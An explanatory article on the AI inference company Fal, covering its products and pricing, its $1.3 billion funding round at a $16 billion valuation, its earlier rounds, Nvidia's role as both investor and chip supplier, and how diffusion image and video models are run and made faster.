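# Fal's $1.3 billion funding round at a $16 billion valuation

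## What Fal is and what it sells

Fal is a San Francisco company that runs other developers' image, video and audio models for paying customers. On 3 November 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.3 billion in a round led by Bessemer Venture Partners. The round valued Fal at $16 billion, double the April figure (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI inference startup Fal doubles its value to $16B*).

Fal's main work is inference, which means running trained AI models. In training, a developer feeds a model an enormous number of examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the outputs are good. Inference happens every time someone uses the trained model, for example by typing a prompt for a picture. The parameters stay fixed while the model computes a result. Training is expensive but ends once the model is ready. Each inference result costs little, but the costs continue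 for as long as people use the model and grow with its popularity.

Both kinds of work run on GPUs, chips (mostly Nvidia's) that do many calculations at once. GPUs are expensive and often scarce, and an idle one still costs money, so keeping a large fleet of them busy is a business in itself. Fal does this for generative media, meaning the images, video, audio and 3D objects that AI models produce.

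### From Python computing to pictures

Burkay Gur, the chief executive, previously worked in machine learning at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Gorkem Yurtseven, the chief technology officer, worked at Amazon, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with fal*. They founded Fal in 2021. Their original aim, according to the history they published on Fal's blog in July 2025, was to scale computing for Python, the programming language used for most data and machine-learning work. A programmer would write ordinary code and Fal would find the machines to run it on.

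Jennifer Li of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an early backer, recalls in *Investing in fal* (2025) that Fal went through "a few iterations on different ideas." One was a tool for data pipelines built with dbt, software that companies use to clean and reshape the data in their warehouses.

In late 2022 the founders were playing with DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and found them astonishing but very slow. Batuhan Taskaya, Fal's head of engineering, remembers a single image taking about 15 seconds. Unlike the other two, Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, meaning that its makers had published the trained parameters, so anyone could download it, run it and try to make it faster. Fal's engineers worked obsessively to speed it up, showed people the result, and then let them use the faster model through Fal's platform, where usage grew. Latent Space's *A Technical History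 of Generative Media* names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the company's first major hit after the change of direction.

Fal stayed with image models when ChatGPT had just made language models the obvious thing to work on. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *The Rise of Generative Media*, Gur says the idea of artificial general intelligence was drawing nearly all the money and talent toward text, while Fal had a few image customers who were growing very fast. Yurtseven adds two reasons others passed over the market. Nobody could point to a clear industrial use for image models, whereas language models had search and customer support. Research spending on image models was also lower, so their results looked like toys for longer.

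Investors also worried about "omni" models, giant systems that many people expected to produce text, code, images, audio and video alike. If one kind of model did everything, there would be one way of running it, and a company that specialised in images would lose its advantage. So far this has not happened, at least not in a way that hurts Fal. Yurtseven says that the best model for enlarging images does only that, and that the best image generator and the best image editor are different models. But he grants that omni models might still win, so they remain a risk to the business.

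Gur recalls that the founders put "generative media" on their website two or three months before OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024. It was a good call, but also partly luck, as Gur more or less admits. He says that at first they did not know how big the market would get and were just curious about running image models faster. The accounts of this change of direction come from the founders and their investors, after the bet had paid off, and they differ slightly. According to Fal's blog, the team was working intensively on Stable Diffusion soon after late 2022, but according to Latent Space, it was still building the dbt tool two years before its podcast, which would be around 2023. The two efforts probably overlapped.

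### Three products

The first product, Model APIs, is most of what a newcomer sees on Fal's site. An API is an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive results. On its home page, *Generative media platform for developers*, Fal advertises more than 1,000 models behind one such interface. A developer who has learned to call one model can call the others in much the same way, which helps because customers combine models. Yurtseven told Sequoia that Fal's top 100 customers use 14 different models at the same time, often in a chain where one makes a still image, the next enlarges it, and a third animates it.

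The figure of 1,000 slightly overstates the number of distinct models, because versions of a model for different tasks, such as text-to-video and image-to-video, have separate entries in the catalogue. When the total was about 600, Taskaya estimated that about 50 were in active use at any moment, with a very long tail of less-used models. Fal also doesn't run every model itself. Its *FAQ* explains that models labelled "Partner API" run on partners' machines. For those, Fal only lists the models and handles billing.

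Fal charges for Model API output per image or megapixel, per second of video, and per thousand characters of speech. In October 2026, its *Pricing* page listed video models at 1.5 to 7 cents a second, or 7.5 to 35 cents for a five-second clip. Image models ranged from a third of a cent per megapixel to 15 cents an image, except for one at a dollar a unit.

The second product is for customers who have their own model. Fal calls it Serverless, an industry term meaning that the provider assigns chips to each request and the customer manages no machines. The customer uploads code and a model, and Fal runs as many copies as the traffic needs and runs none when there is no traffic. Fal opened this to outside teams in July 2025, though its staff still approve each account.

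Here, according to Fal's documentation, the customer instead pays for every second that a copy of the model is running, including time spent loading and waiting for work. Two GPUs running for a minute are billed as 120 GPU-seconds, even if no one requests an image.

Compute, the third product, is closest to plain rental. The customer gets a dedicated machine with one or eight Nvidia H100 chips, installs whatever it likes and pays by the hour until it switches the machine off. Fal's *Introduction to Compute* recommends this for training, fine-tuning (adjusting a trained model to a narrower purpose) and long batch jobs. For bigger jobs, customers can link several eight-chip machines over a fast network. An H100 was $4.50 an hour on the October price list, or as little as $2.49 on better terms. The home page still advertised GPUs from $1.89, so a quoted price depends on which page it came from.

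The three products differ commercially in who pays for an idle or slow chip. The customer does for Compute and Serverless, but Fal does for Model APIs, because it charges the same few cents for a clip whether the GPU takes three seconds or thirty to make it. If Fal's engineers halve the time a model needs, the company keeps the saving until competition forces the price down.

### One request, from prompt to bill

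Suppose a design app uses a model on Fal to turn a sentence into a five-second video. A user types "a sunset over mountains" and presses a button.

The app's server sends a short message to Fal's address for that model, containing the prompt and a secret key that identifies the account. The key has to stay on the server because anyone could copy it from a user's browser and spend the app's money. Fal puts the request in a queue and immediately returns an identification number, along with links for checking on the job, fetching the result or cancelling. This is meant to let the app do other work while it waits, since a video may take a while.

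Next a dispatcher looks for a free runner, which is Fal's word for a running copy of the model on one or more GPUs. Work starts immediately if one is free; otherwise the request waits while Fal starts more. In its guide to how requests move through the system, Fal lists three states that the app can see: in the queue, in progress and completed. If the runner crashes or times out, the request returns to the queue after a short delay and then goes to a different runner, for up to ten attempts, without any action by the app. To save time, a developer can skip the queue and connect directly to a runner, but then Fal doesn't retry failed requests.

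When the clip is ready, Fal stores the file and the app retrieves a link to it. The app can check repeatedly whether the job is done, or it can use a webhook, an address that Fal sends a message to when the job finishes. Fal's *Asynchronous Inference* warns that anyone with the link can watch the video. By default the file stays up for at least seven days, and developers who want to keep it longer should save a copy.

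Customers usually buy credits in advance, and Fal deducts the price of each output. At 5 cents a second, this clip costs 25 cents. Fal doesn't charge for time in the queue or for failures on its side, but it may charge for a customer's faulty request if the request used GPU time before the error was detected. Unused credits expire after a year. Large customers can get invoices and negotiated prices instead.

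Fal limits how many requests a customer can run at once, based on how much the customer has spent. A new account can run two, and the limit rises with purchases to 40. Customers who want a higher limit have to talk to the sales team. Requests over the limit wait in a queue.

Fal promises in its documentation that its queue has no maximum length and never drops a request. But requests can still wait a long time if Fal has too few chips, which is a problem for apps whose users expect their video within a minute. In the summer of 2026, demand exceeded Fal's computing capacity, and Gur told Bloomberg that the company was unable to serve its customers and had to rate limit them, or cap how many requests each could send.

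### Who buys it, and how big the company is

Many people use Fal through other companies' products without having heard of it. Its home page carries endorsements from Canva, the online design tool, Perplexity, the AI search company, and Quora, whose app Poe gives access to many AI models. Canva and Perplexity offer general praise, while Adam D'Angelo, Quora's chief executive, says Fal powers 40% of Poe's official image and video bots. On its newer *Enterprise Hub* page, Fal puts its share at 50% of Poe's image and video generation. The two figures can't be compared to measure growth, because the first counts bots and the second counts output.

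The same page also lists other companies, including Adobe, Autodesk, Shopify and the music generator Suno, and in May 2026 Fal also named Amazon MGM Studios. A logo on the page shows that a company has used the service, but not how much that company spends or whether it would be hard to replace.

The founders give several examples of how Fal is used. Gur mentions Adaptive Security, which generates different security training for each employee on the fly, and Faith, an app that tells Bible stories in generated video. Advertising is a large category, particularly imitations of casual clips in which somebody holds up a product and talks about it. New studios are also making series and feature films with generated video. Shopify helped Fal build a tool that lets marketing staff and product managers string models together without writing code.

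Fal lists more than 1.5 million developers on its home page but 2.5 million on its pricing and enterprise pages. Its May 2026 announcement also gave 2.5 million, so the home page is most likely out of date. Li put the figure at more than a million in February 2025, and *The pivot that paid off*, a First Round Capital podcast with Yurtseven, put it at two million, plus more than 300 enterprises. All these figures come from the company or its investors, and none comes with a definition of "developer", so the counts could include both teams that send a million requests a day and students who opened an account once and left.

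Staff numbers are more certain. Fal had about 45 people at the time of the First Round podcast and 70 in December 2025, when *Our Series D* announced the funding it raised two rounds before this one. By November 2026 it had 185, more than two and a half times as many as eleven months earlier. That is still a small staff for a company valued at $16 billion, or about $86 million per employee.

### From models to finished work

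The three products are designed for customers who can program or who employ people who can. On 12 August 2026 Fal launched fal Agent for everybody else. It runs in a browser and takes instructions in conversation. If the user describes an advertisement, for example, the agent chooses the models, writes the prompts, runs them, retries the failures and arranges the clips on a timeline with sound. For larger jobs it first draws up a plan, and the user can edit the plan and set points where work must stop for approval. Fal's product page promises characters that look the same from scene to scene, a common weakness of generated video, but this is a marketing claim and the page gives no measurements to support it.

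Each picture or clip the agent makes is a standard model request, queued and priced like any other. According to Fal's guide, the agent is in early access, and its own reasoning, web searches and editing are free for now. Fal therefore earns money from the agent only through the extra requests it sends to the models. The agent is also a creative tool, which moves Fal closer to the business of some of its best-known customers, including Canva and Adobe, which buy models from Fal to sell creative tools.

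## How the funding round was put together

Computing for a fast-growing service is expensive, and Fal has raised money by selling shares. In a funding round, a private company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at an agreed price. The company never has to repay the money. Startups label their rounds by letter, so Series F is the sixth round after an initial "seed" round. One investor, called the lead, negotiates the price and usually invests the most, and the others mostly accept those terms. Leads often get a board seat. When Andreessen Horowitz and Notable Capital led Series B in February 2025, for example, Fal gave board seats to Jennifer Li and Glenn Solomon, one from each firm.

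A headline valuation such as Fal's $16 billion is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, including those that founders and employees hold. This assumes that every share is worth as much as a new one, which tends to overstate the company's value. Investors in startups usually buy preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company later sells for a low price. Founders and employees mostly hold ordinary shares, which are worth less for that reason. Press reports on Fal's Series F round don't describe the rights that its shares carry.

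Bessemer led Fal's $1.3 billion Series F, which closed in October 2026. Stanciuc, following Bloomberg, lists the other investors as Nvidia, the fund manager T. Rowe Price, and the venture firms Sound Ventures and HOF Capital. How much each of them invested is not public.

Bessemer first invested in Fal in the Series B, as three of its investors announced in *fal is powering the generative media transformation* (Goldberg, Alhumedhi and Nagda, 2025), and it bought more in the next two rounds. It had therefore followed Fal closely for twenty months and probably knew the business better than any outsider could. But a high price in the new round also raised the reported value of its earlier shares, so Bessemer had less reason to haggle than a newcomer. T. Rowe Price, Sound Ventures and HOF Capital aren't among the named backers of earlier rounds. They probably had no existing stake to affect their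 view of the price, but they didn't negotiate it.

Some headlines gave the sum as $1.65 billion, which is the total for Series E and Series F, as Tech.eu's *Fal doubles valuation to $16B after $1.3B Series F* (2026) explains. Fal announced both rounds at the same time. EconoTimes' *Fal Secures $1.3 Billion as Its Valuation Doubles to $16 Billion* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's breakdown of the total into $350 million in April, led by Sequoia Capital at an $8 billion valuation, and $1.3 billion in Series F. Fal therefore raised only the $1.3 billion at the $16 billion valuation. The April investors bought in at half that valuation or possibly less.

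### From $1.5 billion to $16 billion

*Fal raises $1.3 billion as AI inference startup doubles valuation to $16B* (Rojas, 2026) gives the valuations from Series C onward. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, has details of the earlier rounds.

| Round | Date | Raised | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Before 2025 | $9 million | Andreessen Horowitz | Not known |
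| Series A | Before 2025 | $14 million | Kindred Ventures | Not known |
| Series B | February 2025 | $49 million | Notable Capital, Andreessen Horowitz | About $500 million |
| Series C | July 2025 | $125 million | Meritech Capital | $1.5 billion |
| Series D | December 2025 | $140 million | Sequoia Capital | $4.5 billion |
| Series E | April 2026 | $350 million | Sequoia Capital | $8 billion |
| Series F | October 2026 | $1.3 billion | Bessemer Venture Partners | $16 billion |

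Fal's valuation rose almost elevenfold in the fifteen months from July 2025 to October 2026. It tripled in the first five months, grew by 78% in the next four and doubled in the last six. Series F raised nearly twice as much as the six earlier rounds combined.

Some of these valuations are better supported than others. The Series B figure deserves some caution because its source, Sacra's *Fal.ai at $95M/year growing 4,650% YoY*, misdates that round to July. Capital Brief's *AI startup FAL gains USD4.5b valuation with Sequoia-led funding* attributes the $4.5 billion Series D valuation to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

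The funding amounts for 2025 leave more than $63 million unexplained. Fal put its total funding at $72 million after Series B. Adding $125 million for Series C and $140 million for Series D makes $337 million, but Tech.eu's *Fal raises $140M Series D to power the next era* (2025) gave a total of over $400 million.

The extra money probably comes from a round reported in October 2025. Data Phoenix relayed a claim from people close to the deal that Fal had raised more than $250 million at a valuation above $4 billion, with Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins taking part. Adding $250 million to the $197 million Fal had raised by July gives $447 million, which fits "over $400 million". Sacra's total of $587 million for the period before Series E is exactly the sum of $197 million, $250 million and $140 million.

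Sacra's total may well count one deal twice, as an October round and as Series D. Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins, named in the October round, are also the main new investors in Series D, and the two valuations nearly match. SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI provider fal nabs $140M amid rapid growth* (2025) called Series D the third round of the year, after Series B and Series C, so a separate October round would have made it the fourth.

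It is unclear why the October sources' figure of $250 million became $140 million. The investors may have spent the other $110 million or so on shares that founders, employees or early backers already owned. In a secondary sale like this, the money goes to the sellers rather than the company. Capital Brief describes the $140 million as "fresh funding", which would fit this explanation, but nobody has confirmed it. The October sources may also have had the wrong number.

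Whether some of the money bought existing shares matters more for Series F. If it did, Fal has less than $1.3 billion to spend on computing power and staff. Press reports on the round don't mention a secondary sale, but they don't rule one out.

### How big a slice the investors bought

The size of the investors' stake depends on whether the $16 billion valuation includes the $1.3 billion they invested. A pre-money valuation is the company's value just before the investment, and a post-money valuation includes the investment.

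If the $16 billion valuation is post-money, Fal was worth $14.7 billion before the round, and the new investors own 1.3/16, or about 8.1%, of the company. If it is pre-money, Fal is worth $17.3 billion including the new cash, and the new investors own 1.3/17.3, or about 7.5%.

No source specifies whether Fal's $16 billion valuation includes the $1.3 billion raised. Reports on other startups sometimes do. Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) put the robotics startup Physical Intelligence at more than $11 billion "including dollars raised". *Runway, Luma in Talks for Multibillion-Dollar Fundraises as Revenue Picks Up*, by Palazzolo, Drew and Muppidi, put the video company Runway at at least $5 billion "before the investment". For Fal, a post-money valuation, which includes the new investment, is the better guess, since startups usually prefer to announce the larger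 number.

The difference is small as a share of the company, but it changes what "doubled" means. Suppose both the April and October valuations are post-money. Then the shares that existed after the April round were worth $8 billion at the time and $14.7 billion in October, because the other $1.3 billion is new cash. An investor who bought in April has made about 84%. The gain is a full 100% only if the $8 billion is post-money and the $16 billion is pre-money. (Any new shares for employees would reduce both figures slightly.)

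Founders like raising money at quickly rising prices because they give up little of the company each time. If all the valuations are post-money, Fal sold 8.3% in Series C, 3.1% in Series D, 4.4% in Series E and 8.1% in Series F. Somebody who owned 10% before Series C and then neither bought nor sold would still own about 7.8%, and the paper value of that stake would have risen from about $138 million to $1.25 billion. Fal raised $1.9 billion in those four rounds for about 22% of its shares.

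### Two prices in one round

These percentages assume that everyone in a round paid the same price, which may not be true of Series E. The Information reported on 18 March 2026 that Fal was in talks to raise $300 million to $350 million at a valuation of around $8 billion, citing one person with direct knowledge of the fundraising. According to Sacra, the round was to have two tranches, or parts sold at different prices, and only the higher-priced tranche was at the $8 billion valuation. Sacra doesn't give the price of the other.

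Deals like this have become common in the AI boom. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by a Silicon Valley deal lawyer, explains that the lead investor usually buys first at a lower valuation, and a second tranche closes at a much higher one, often within weeks. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* describes an extreme case. Starcloud, which wants to put data centres in space, announced in March that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. Its press release mentioned two tranches but did not give the valuation of the first, which the venture firm Benchmark led alone. Two people familiar with the deal told Newcomer it was $250 million. The second tranche closed only days after the first.

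In a hypothetical example, a company starts with 90 million shares. The lead investor buys 10 million new shares at $10 each, paying $100 million, which values the company at $1 billion (100 million shares at $10). A week later, other investors pay another $100 million for 5 million new shares at $20 each, which values the company at $2.1 billion (105 million shares at $20).

The company truthfully announces that it has raised $200 million at a $2.1 billion valuation, but the investors paid an average of $13.33 a share for 15 million shares. At that price the whole company would be worth $1.4 billion, so the headline valuation is 50% higher than the average price implies. The headline figures also imply that the investors own 9.5% of the company ($200 million divided by $2.1 billion), when they own 14.3% (15 million of 105 million shares).

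EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, explains why both sides agree to this. The lead can show its own backers an almost instant gain, which is 100% in a week in the invented example. The startup looks like the leader in its field, which helps with hiring and partnerships. The later investors pay more for the same company, and Newcomer attributes this to the lead firm's prestige, saying that other investors want to be in a deal that Benchmark has led, so the startup gives Benchmark a discount. Wesley Chan of the venture firm FPV Ventures objects that "you can't sell the same product at two different prices," according to EquityZen.

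EquityZen worries mainly about people who take the headline valuation at face value. Buyers of second-hand shares may pay too much, and employees may get stock options at an inflated price. The options problem is probably milder than it sounds, at least in the United States, where companies normally base option prices on an outside appraisal of their ordinary shares. The appraiser can take the cheaper tranche into account, but a job candidate who hears "$8 billion" in an interview has no appraiser to adjust that figure.

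It is not publicly known whether Fal went through with the two tranches. Bloomberg later reported $350 million, the top of the range under discussion in March, at the same valuation, but the published accounts of the finished deal don't mention tranches. Fal may have dropped the idea or just not talked about it. If it did sell a cheaper tranche, the April investors would have bought in at an average valuation below $8 billion. They would also own more than 4.4% of the company and have gained more since April than the headline valuations suggest.

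Reports on the Series F likewise give a single valuation. This is only weak evidence that the round had a single price, because Starcloud's headline gave just one valuation too.

### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia owns part of Fal and makes the chips Fal depends on. Its venture arm, NVentures, first invested in Series D, and Nvidia invested again in Series F. Rojas points out that the investment ties Fal more closely to its main chip supplier.

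Fal's commercial link to Nvidia is partly indirect. Fal rents much of its GPU capacity from cloud companies, according to Sacra, and those companies buy chips from Nvidia. When Fal needs more capacity than the cloud companies have, they order more chips.

Critics call deals of this kind circular financing. As an invented example, suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in a customer, the customer spends it all on computing, and half of that spending returns to Nvidia as chip orders. Nvidia then reports $50 million of sales that it funded with its own money. Its shareholders see strong demand, but some of this demand will last only as long as Nvidia keeps funding its customers.

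The price of the customer's shares may have the same problem. Nvidia can accept a higher valuation than an ordinary investor because it profits from selling chips to the customer as well as from the shares. Critics often cite the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their equipment. Many of those customers went bankrupt, and the manufacturers lost both the loans and the future sales.

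Whether Nvidia's investment created chip sales depends on whether Fal would have bought the computing anyway, and it very likely would have. Fal was already short of computing power in the summer of 2026, and its customers pay for their pictures and videos with money that mostly has no connection to Nvidia. If Bessemer or another investor would gladly have taken Nvidia's place in the round, Nvidia's cash created no chip sales and only gave it a share in the profits of a customer it would have had anyway. Bessemer led the round, so Nvidia probably had little say in the price. Unlike Lucent's customers, Fal has no loan to repay.

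The sums are also tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue, which was $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025 and has grown a great deal since. If Nvidia had invested the entire $1.3 billion and all of it had come back as chip orders, those orders would have equaled about 1% of that year's revenue.

The reply seems convincing for Fal alone but less so for Nvidia's investments as a whole, because Nvidia has backed many companies that use its chips, and many small loops could add up to a large one. Fal's loop could also hurt Fal if a general slump made Nvidia and the venture firms stop investing at the same time.

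Shopify, like Nvidia, is a backer that also does business with Fal. It is a customer, and its venture arm invested in Fal's Series C and Series D rounds. That money could help pay for the service Shopify buys. Both rounds were much smaller than this one, and there are no public figures for Shopify's spending on Fal.

The size of Nvidia's stake is not public either, but the sizes of the rounds put a rough upper limit on it. Series F investors together bought about 8.1% of Fal, and Series D investors bought 3.1%, which later share sales have diluted to about 2.7%. Lead investors usually take the largest part of a round. If Sequoia and Bessemer each took at least as much as Nvidia, Nvidia got at most half of each round, or about 5.4% of the company in total. The real figure is probably well below that, because both rounds had several other investors. This estimate excludes any shares Nvidia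 may have bought in Series E or from existing shareholders.

The reports on the Series F also don't mention any agreement to give Fal priority when chips are scarce. After the summer's shortage, such an agreement could be worth more to Fal than Nvidia's money.

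## How image and video models are run and made faster

Fal can use the new money to buy more chips, but faster software has much the same effect. If a model runs twice as fast, the same chips can make twice as many clips. Speed also affects how much people use a product. Yurtseven told Latent Space that one customer slowed Fal's responses as a test. When images took longer to arrive, people lost interest and made fewer of them.

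Most of the models that Fal speeds up are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture or clip over repeated steps.

### From noise to a clip

Suppose the prompt is again "a sunset over mountains". A text encoder, which is a kind of language model, converts the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It can be large, but it runs only once per clip. The text encoder in MiniMax H3, an open-weight video model, fills about 51.5 GB of memory and finishes in 0.06 seconds, according to vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving AI models.

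The video model works on a latent, a compressed version of the clip that a separate network can expand into pixels, because the clip itself has too many pixels. Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 1280 × 720 pixels contain 110 million. Baseten's *2.3 Image Generation Inference Mechanics* explains that the model processes the latent in small patches, much as a language model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). A typical open video model shrinks the clip eightfold in height and width and fourfold in time, then groups the result into two-by-two patches. That turns the 110 million pixels into 108,000 tokens.

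All these tokens start as noise. The model takes in the whole noisy clip and the encoded prompt, and estimates the clean clip. In flow models, now the most common type, the noisy latent x is a weighted sum of noise, with weight σ, and the clean clip, with weight 1 − σ. The model predicts v, the noise minus the clean clip, so the estimate of the clean clip is x − σv. *Solaris* (2026), a paper on generating Minecraft video, also uses this formula.

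One step isn't enough, because the model's first estimate is something like a blurry average of the countless sunsets that pure noise could become. The software therefore moves only a little way toward the estimate and runs the model again on the slightly cleaner result. Early steps settle the composition, and later steps fill in the detail. After perhaps 50 steps, the noise is gone. A decoder then expands the latent into frames, and ordinary video software packs them into a file.

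vLLM timed these stages for H3 on eight Nvidia B300 chips. Denoising took 51.8 of the 56.9 seconds, or 91%. Decoding took about one second and building the file 1.5 seconds. Anyone who wants a faster video model therefore starts with the denoising.

### What a clip costs

The cost of denoising is roughly:

**steps × passes per step × compute per pass**

A pass is one run of the whole model. Fal's *Serving sub-second Ideogram v4 without quality loss*, a July 2026 account of how its engineers sped up an image model, uses the same equation with the first two terms merged.

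Many models need two passes per step because they use classifier-free guidance, which makes the result follow the prompt more closely. The model runs once with the prompt and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. If c is the prediction with the prompt and u is the prediction without it, the software uses u + w(c − u), with w greater than 1. This works well but doubles the computation per step.

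The compute per pass depends on the number of tokens, n. Much of the model handles each token separately, so that work grows in proportion to n. Attention, the part that keeps the clip consistent, compares every token with every other, so its work grows with n². With 108,000 tokens, the model goes through 11.7 billion pairs in every layer. Doubling the clip's length gives twice the tokens and four times the pairs. Doubling both its width and height gives four times the tokens and 16 times the pairs.

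Running time can grow much more slowly than the square of the clip's length. In vLLM's tests of a faster version of H3, one pass took 0.70 seconds for a 5-second clip, 1.38 for 10 seconds and 2.38 for 15. Tripling the length therefore multiplied the time by 3.4, where growth with the square would have multiplied it by nine. Attention is evidently not yet most of the work at this size, and the shortest clips may not make full use of eight chips. The time does rise faster as clips get longer, since going from 10 to 15 seconds made the clip about 50% longer and increased the time by 72%.

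Yurtseven gave Sequoia Capital a rule of thumb for how much computing different outputs take. If a 200-token answer from a large language model takes one unit, an image takes about 100 and a five-second low-definition clip about 10,000. He estimates that a 4K clip takes ten times more than that.

### Arithmetic and memory

Language models, by contrast, are slow because the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. Take a model with 30 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 60 GB, and a chip that can read 8 trillion bytes and do 2,000 trillion calculations a second, roughly the speeds of an Nvidia B200. To generate one token, the chip has to read all 60 GB from memory, which takes 7.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two calculations per parameter, takes 0.03 milliseconds.

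A video model of the same size also reads 60 GB per pass, but it applies those parameters to 108,000 tokens at once. Reading the parameters still takes 7.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes more than three seconds, not counting attention, so memory speed hardly affects the total time.

Companies that serve language models reduce this wait by processing many users' requests together, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, or by using a small model to predict several tokens that the large model then checks in one pass. Neither method helps much with video, because generating a single clip already uses all the arithmetic the chip can do. The developers of PyTorch, the software library on which most AI models run, also found that their language-model optimisations didn't fully carry over to diffusion models. Baseten, which also runs models for customers, notes that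 each copy of a video model handles one request at a time, so more traffic requires more copies.

Taskaya told Sequoia that arithmetic also becomes the limit for language models when they serve enough users at once. Baseten's *6.5 Image Generation Models* points out that image models reach their arithmetic limit only when the code is well written. Otherwise they, too, are limited by memory.

### Fewer passes

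A model that takes 50 steps with two passes each makes 100 passes per clip. If engineers can get an equally good clip from four steps with one pass each, they cut the number of passes 25-fold.

With 25 times fewer passes, the clip arrives less than 25 times sooner, because the other steps take as long as before. If each pass takes half a second, and encoding, decoding and file-building together take three seconds, the total falls from 53 seconds to five, a factor of 10.6. FastH3, a four-pass version of H3 from the open-source project FastVideo, shows the same effect. For a ten-second clip, vLLM measured 5.5 seconds of denoising and three seconds of decoding and file-building, which grew from a negligible share of the wait to about a third.

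Getting to four steps takes distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce the results of a slower teacher. According to Fal's engineers, the obvious method of running both on the same noise and penalising the student for every difference fails when the student takes far fewer steps. The student skips most of the teacher's intermediate stages, so this method trains it to match a path it can't follow.

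Distribution matching distillation, the basis of most current recipes, trains the student without requiring each of its images to match a particular image from the teacher. The student makes an image, and the training software adds some noise to it. The frozen teacher and another network, which keeps learning what the student's own images look like, each predict how to remove the noise. The difference between their predictions is used to adjust the student so that its images as a whole become more like the teacher's.

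Fal used a version of this for Ideogram V4. The first student composed images well and followed prompts, but its images weren't quite sharp enough. Fal's engineers then added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and trained the student to fool it. This training tends to collapse when the student is weak, because the discriminator immediately tells its images from real ones and the student learns nothing. Fal avoided that by starting with a student that was already good. The engineers also removed the second guidance pass by training the model to predict the combined result in one pass.

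The main risks of distillation are soft textures and less variety, meaning that different random starting points produce similar images. Variety is harder to check than sharpness because you have to compare several images to see it.

The software can also skip work by reusing intermediate results. These are often nearly the same in neighbouring steps, so it can store some of them and recompute only when they have changed enough. This needs no training, but the output can lose detail or movement if the software reuses a result that should have changed. Reuse also saves less work after distillation, because results differ more between four large steps than between 50 small ones. Taskaya lists this kind of caching as part of Fal's engine but gives no figures. vLLM supports it for H3 but left it out of its speed comparison because the gain varies by deployment and each deployment needs its own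 quality check.

### Cheaper passes

Models usually store numbers in 16 bits. Using eight or four bits makes the arithmetic faster and saves memory, but the numbers have to be rounded. A four-bit number can take at most 16 values, so the software groups numbers into small blocks and gives each block its own scale.

Fal found that four-bit numbers washed out the colours in Ideogram V4, especially the reds. Each denoising step starts from the result of the previous one, so small rounding errors accumulate. Correcting the colours afterwards didn't work because the information was already gone. Fal instead trained the model with the rounding switched on, which worked because the parameters settled at values where rounding does little harm. An earlier attempt had compared a rounded student model with a teacher model, but the training didn't account for the rounding. The measured error fell for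 thousands of training steps but the pictures hardly improved, so the engineers concluded they had to judge quality by eye.

Lower-precision numbers speed up whole models much less than they speed up the chip's arithmetic. According to Baseten, a B200 does four-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as 16-bit. In their post on the new number formats, the PyTorch developers report speed-ups for whole image and video models on that chip of at most 1.26-fold with eight-bit numbers and 1.68-fold with four-bit numbers. In vLLM, eight-bit numbers cut running time on H3 by only 5% but peak memory by 39%.

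Sparse attention reduces the n² term by skipping pairs of tokens that the software estimates are unimportant. For example, a patch of sky in the first second may have little to do with a rock in the fourth. If the estimate is wrong, distant parts of the clip can become inconsistent, for instance when an object changes after passing behind something. Models usually need some retraining to work well with sparse attention. With a sparse version of FastH3, vLLM cut the time for a 10-second clip from 9.8 to 7.3 seconds, and for a 15-second clip from 14.2 to 10.8.

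vLLM also tried two shortcuts on the original H3 without retraining. Eight-bit attention made the model 1.21 times as fast, and skipping unimportant parts of the attention calculation made it 1.08 times as fast. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, the eight-bit version scored 0.37 and the skipping version 0.09, where zero means identical. That shows the first shortcut changes the clip much more, but a different clip isn't necessarily a worse one.

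Custom GPU code is the safest of these methods because it does the same mathematics. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip. In ordinary code, one kernel multiplies two large tables of numbers and writes the result to memory, then another reads it back, makes a small adjustment and writes it again. The adjustment takes very little time, but writing to memory and reading back is slow. Fal's *Crafting Efficient Kernels with Epilogue Fusion* describes combining the two kernels into one that makes the adjustment while the numbers are still on the chip.

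One adjustment in Ideogram V4 needs 256 numbers at a time, but the standard code delivers them in two halves and stores the first before the second arrives. Fal's engineers wrote a version that holds the first half until the second arrives. Fal's *Chasing 6+ TB/s* describes a kernel that converts numbers to eight bits. The largest early gain came from dividing the job into more pieces so the chip was never idle, which raised the speed from 1.3 to 3.3 trillion bytes a second. Further work took it past 6 trillion.

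Writing kernels for every model by hand would take far too long, so Fal built a compiler. It records what a model does as it runs, looks for familiar patterns and replaces them with fast kernels. Taskaya told Latent Space in 2025 that Fal had more than 100 hand-written kernels and tens of thousands of automatically generated variants. He said the general engine gets most diffusion models 70% or 80% of the way, and engineers write extra kernels for the parts unique to each model. Customers can apply some of these optimizations to their own models with one function, which Fal's *Runtime Model Optimizations* labels experimental.

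### Many chips for one clip, and live video

Splitting a video clip across chips generates it faster without affecting quality. In a method called Ulysses, each chip holds one slice of the clip for most of each pass through the model. Attention uses the whole clip, so the chips first exchange data until each has every token but only some of the attention heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. After attention, the chips exchange data again so that each holds a single slice.

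These exchanges take time, so Fal's engineers tried to overlap them with other work. Fal's *Ulysses Unbound* reports tests on up to eight B200s. Sending one set of data while computing the next shortened the stage before attention by about a quarter, but the whole step by only 3%. Another method saved 5% of the step on two chips and almost nothing on eight.

Splitting a clip across several chips shortens the customer's wait but doesn't make the clip cheaper to generate. Eight chips that finish in nine seconds use 72 chip-seconds, and one chip would probably use somewhat fewer because it doesn't have to exchange data with others.

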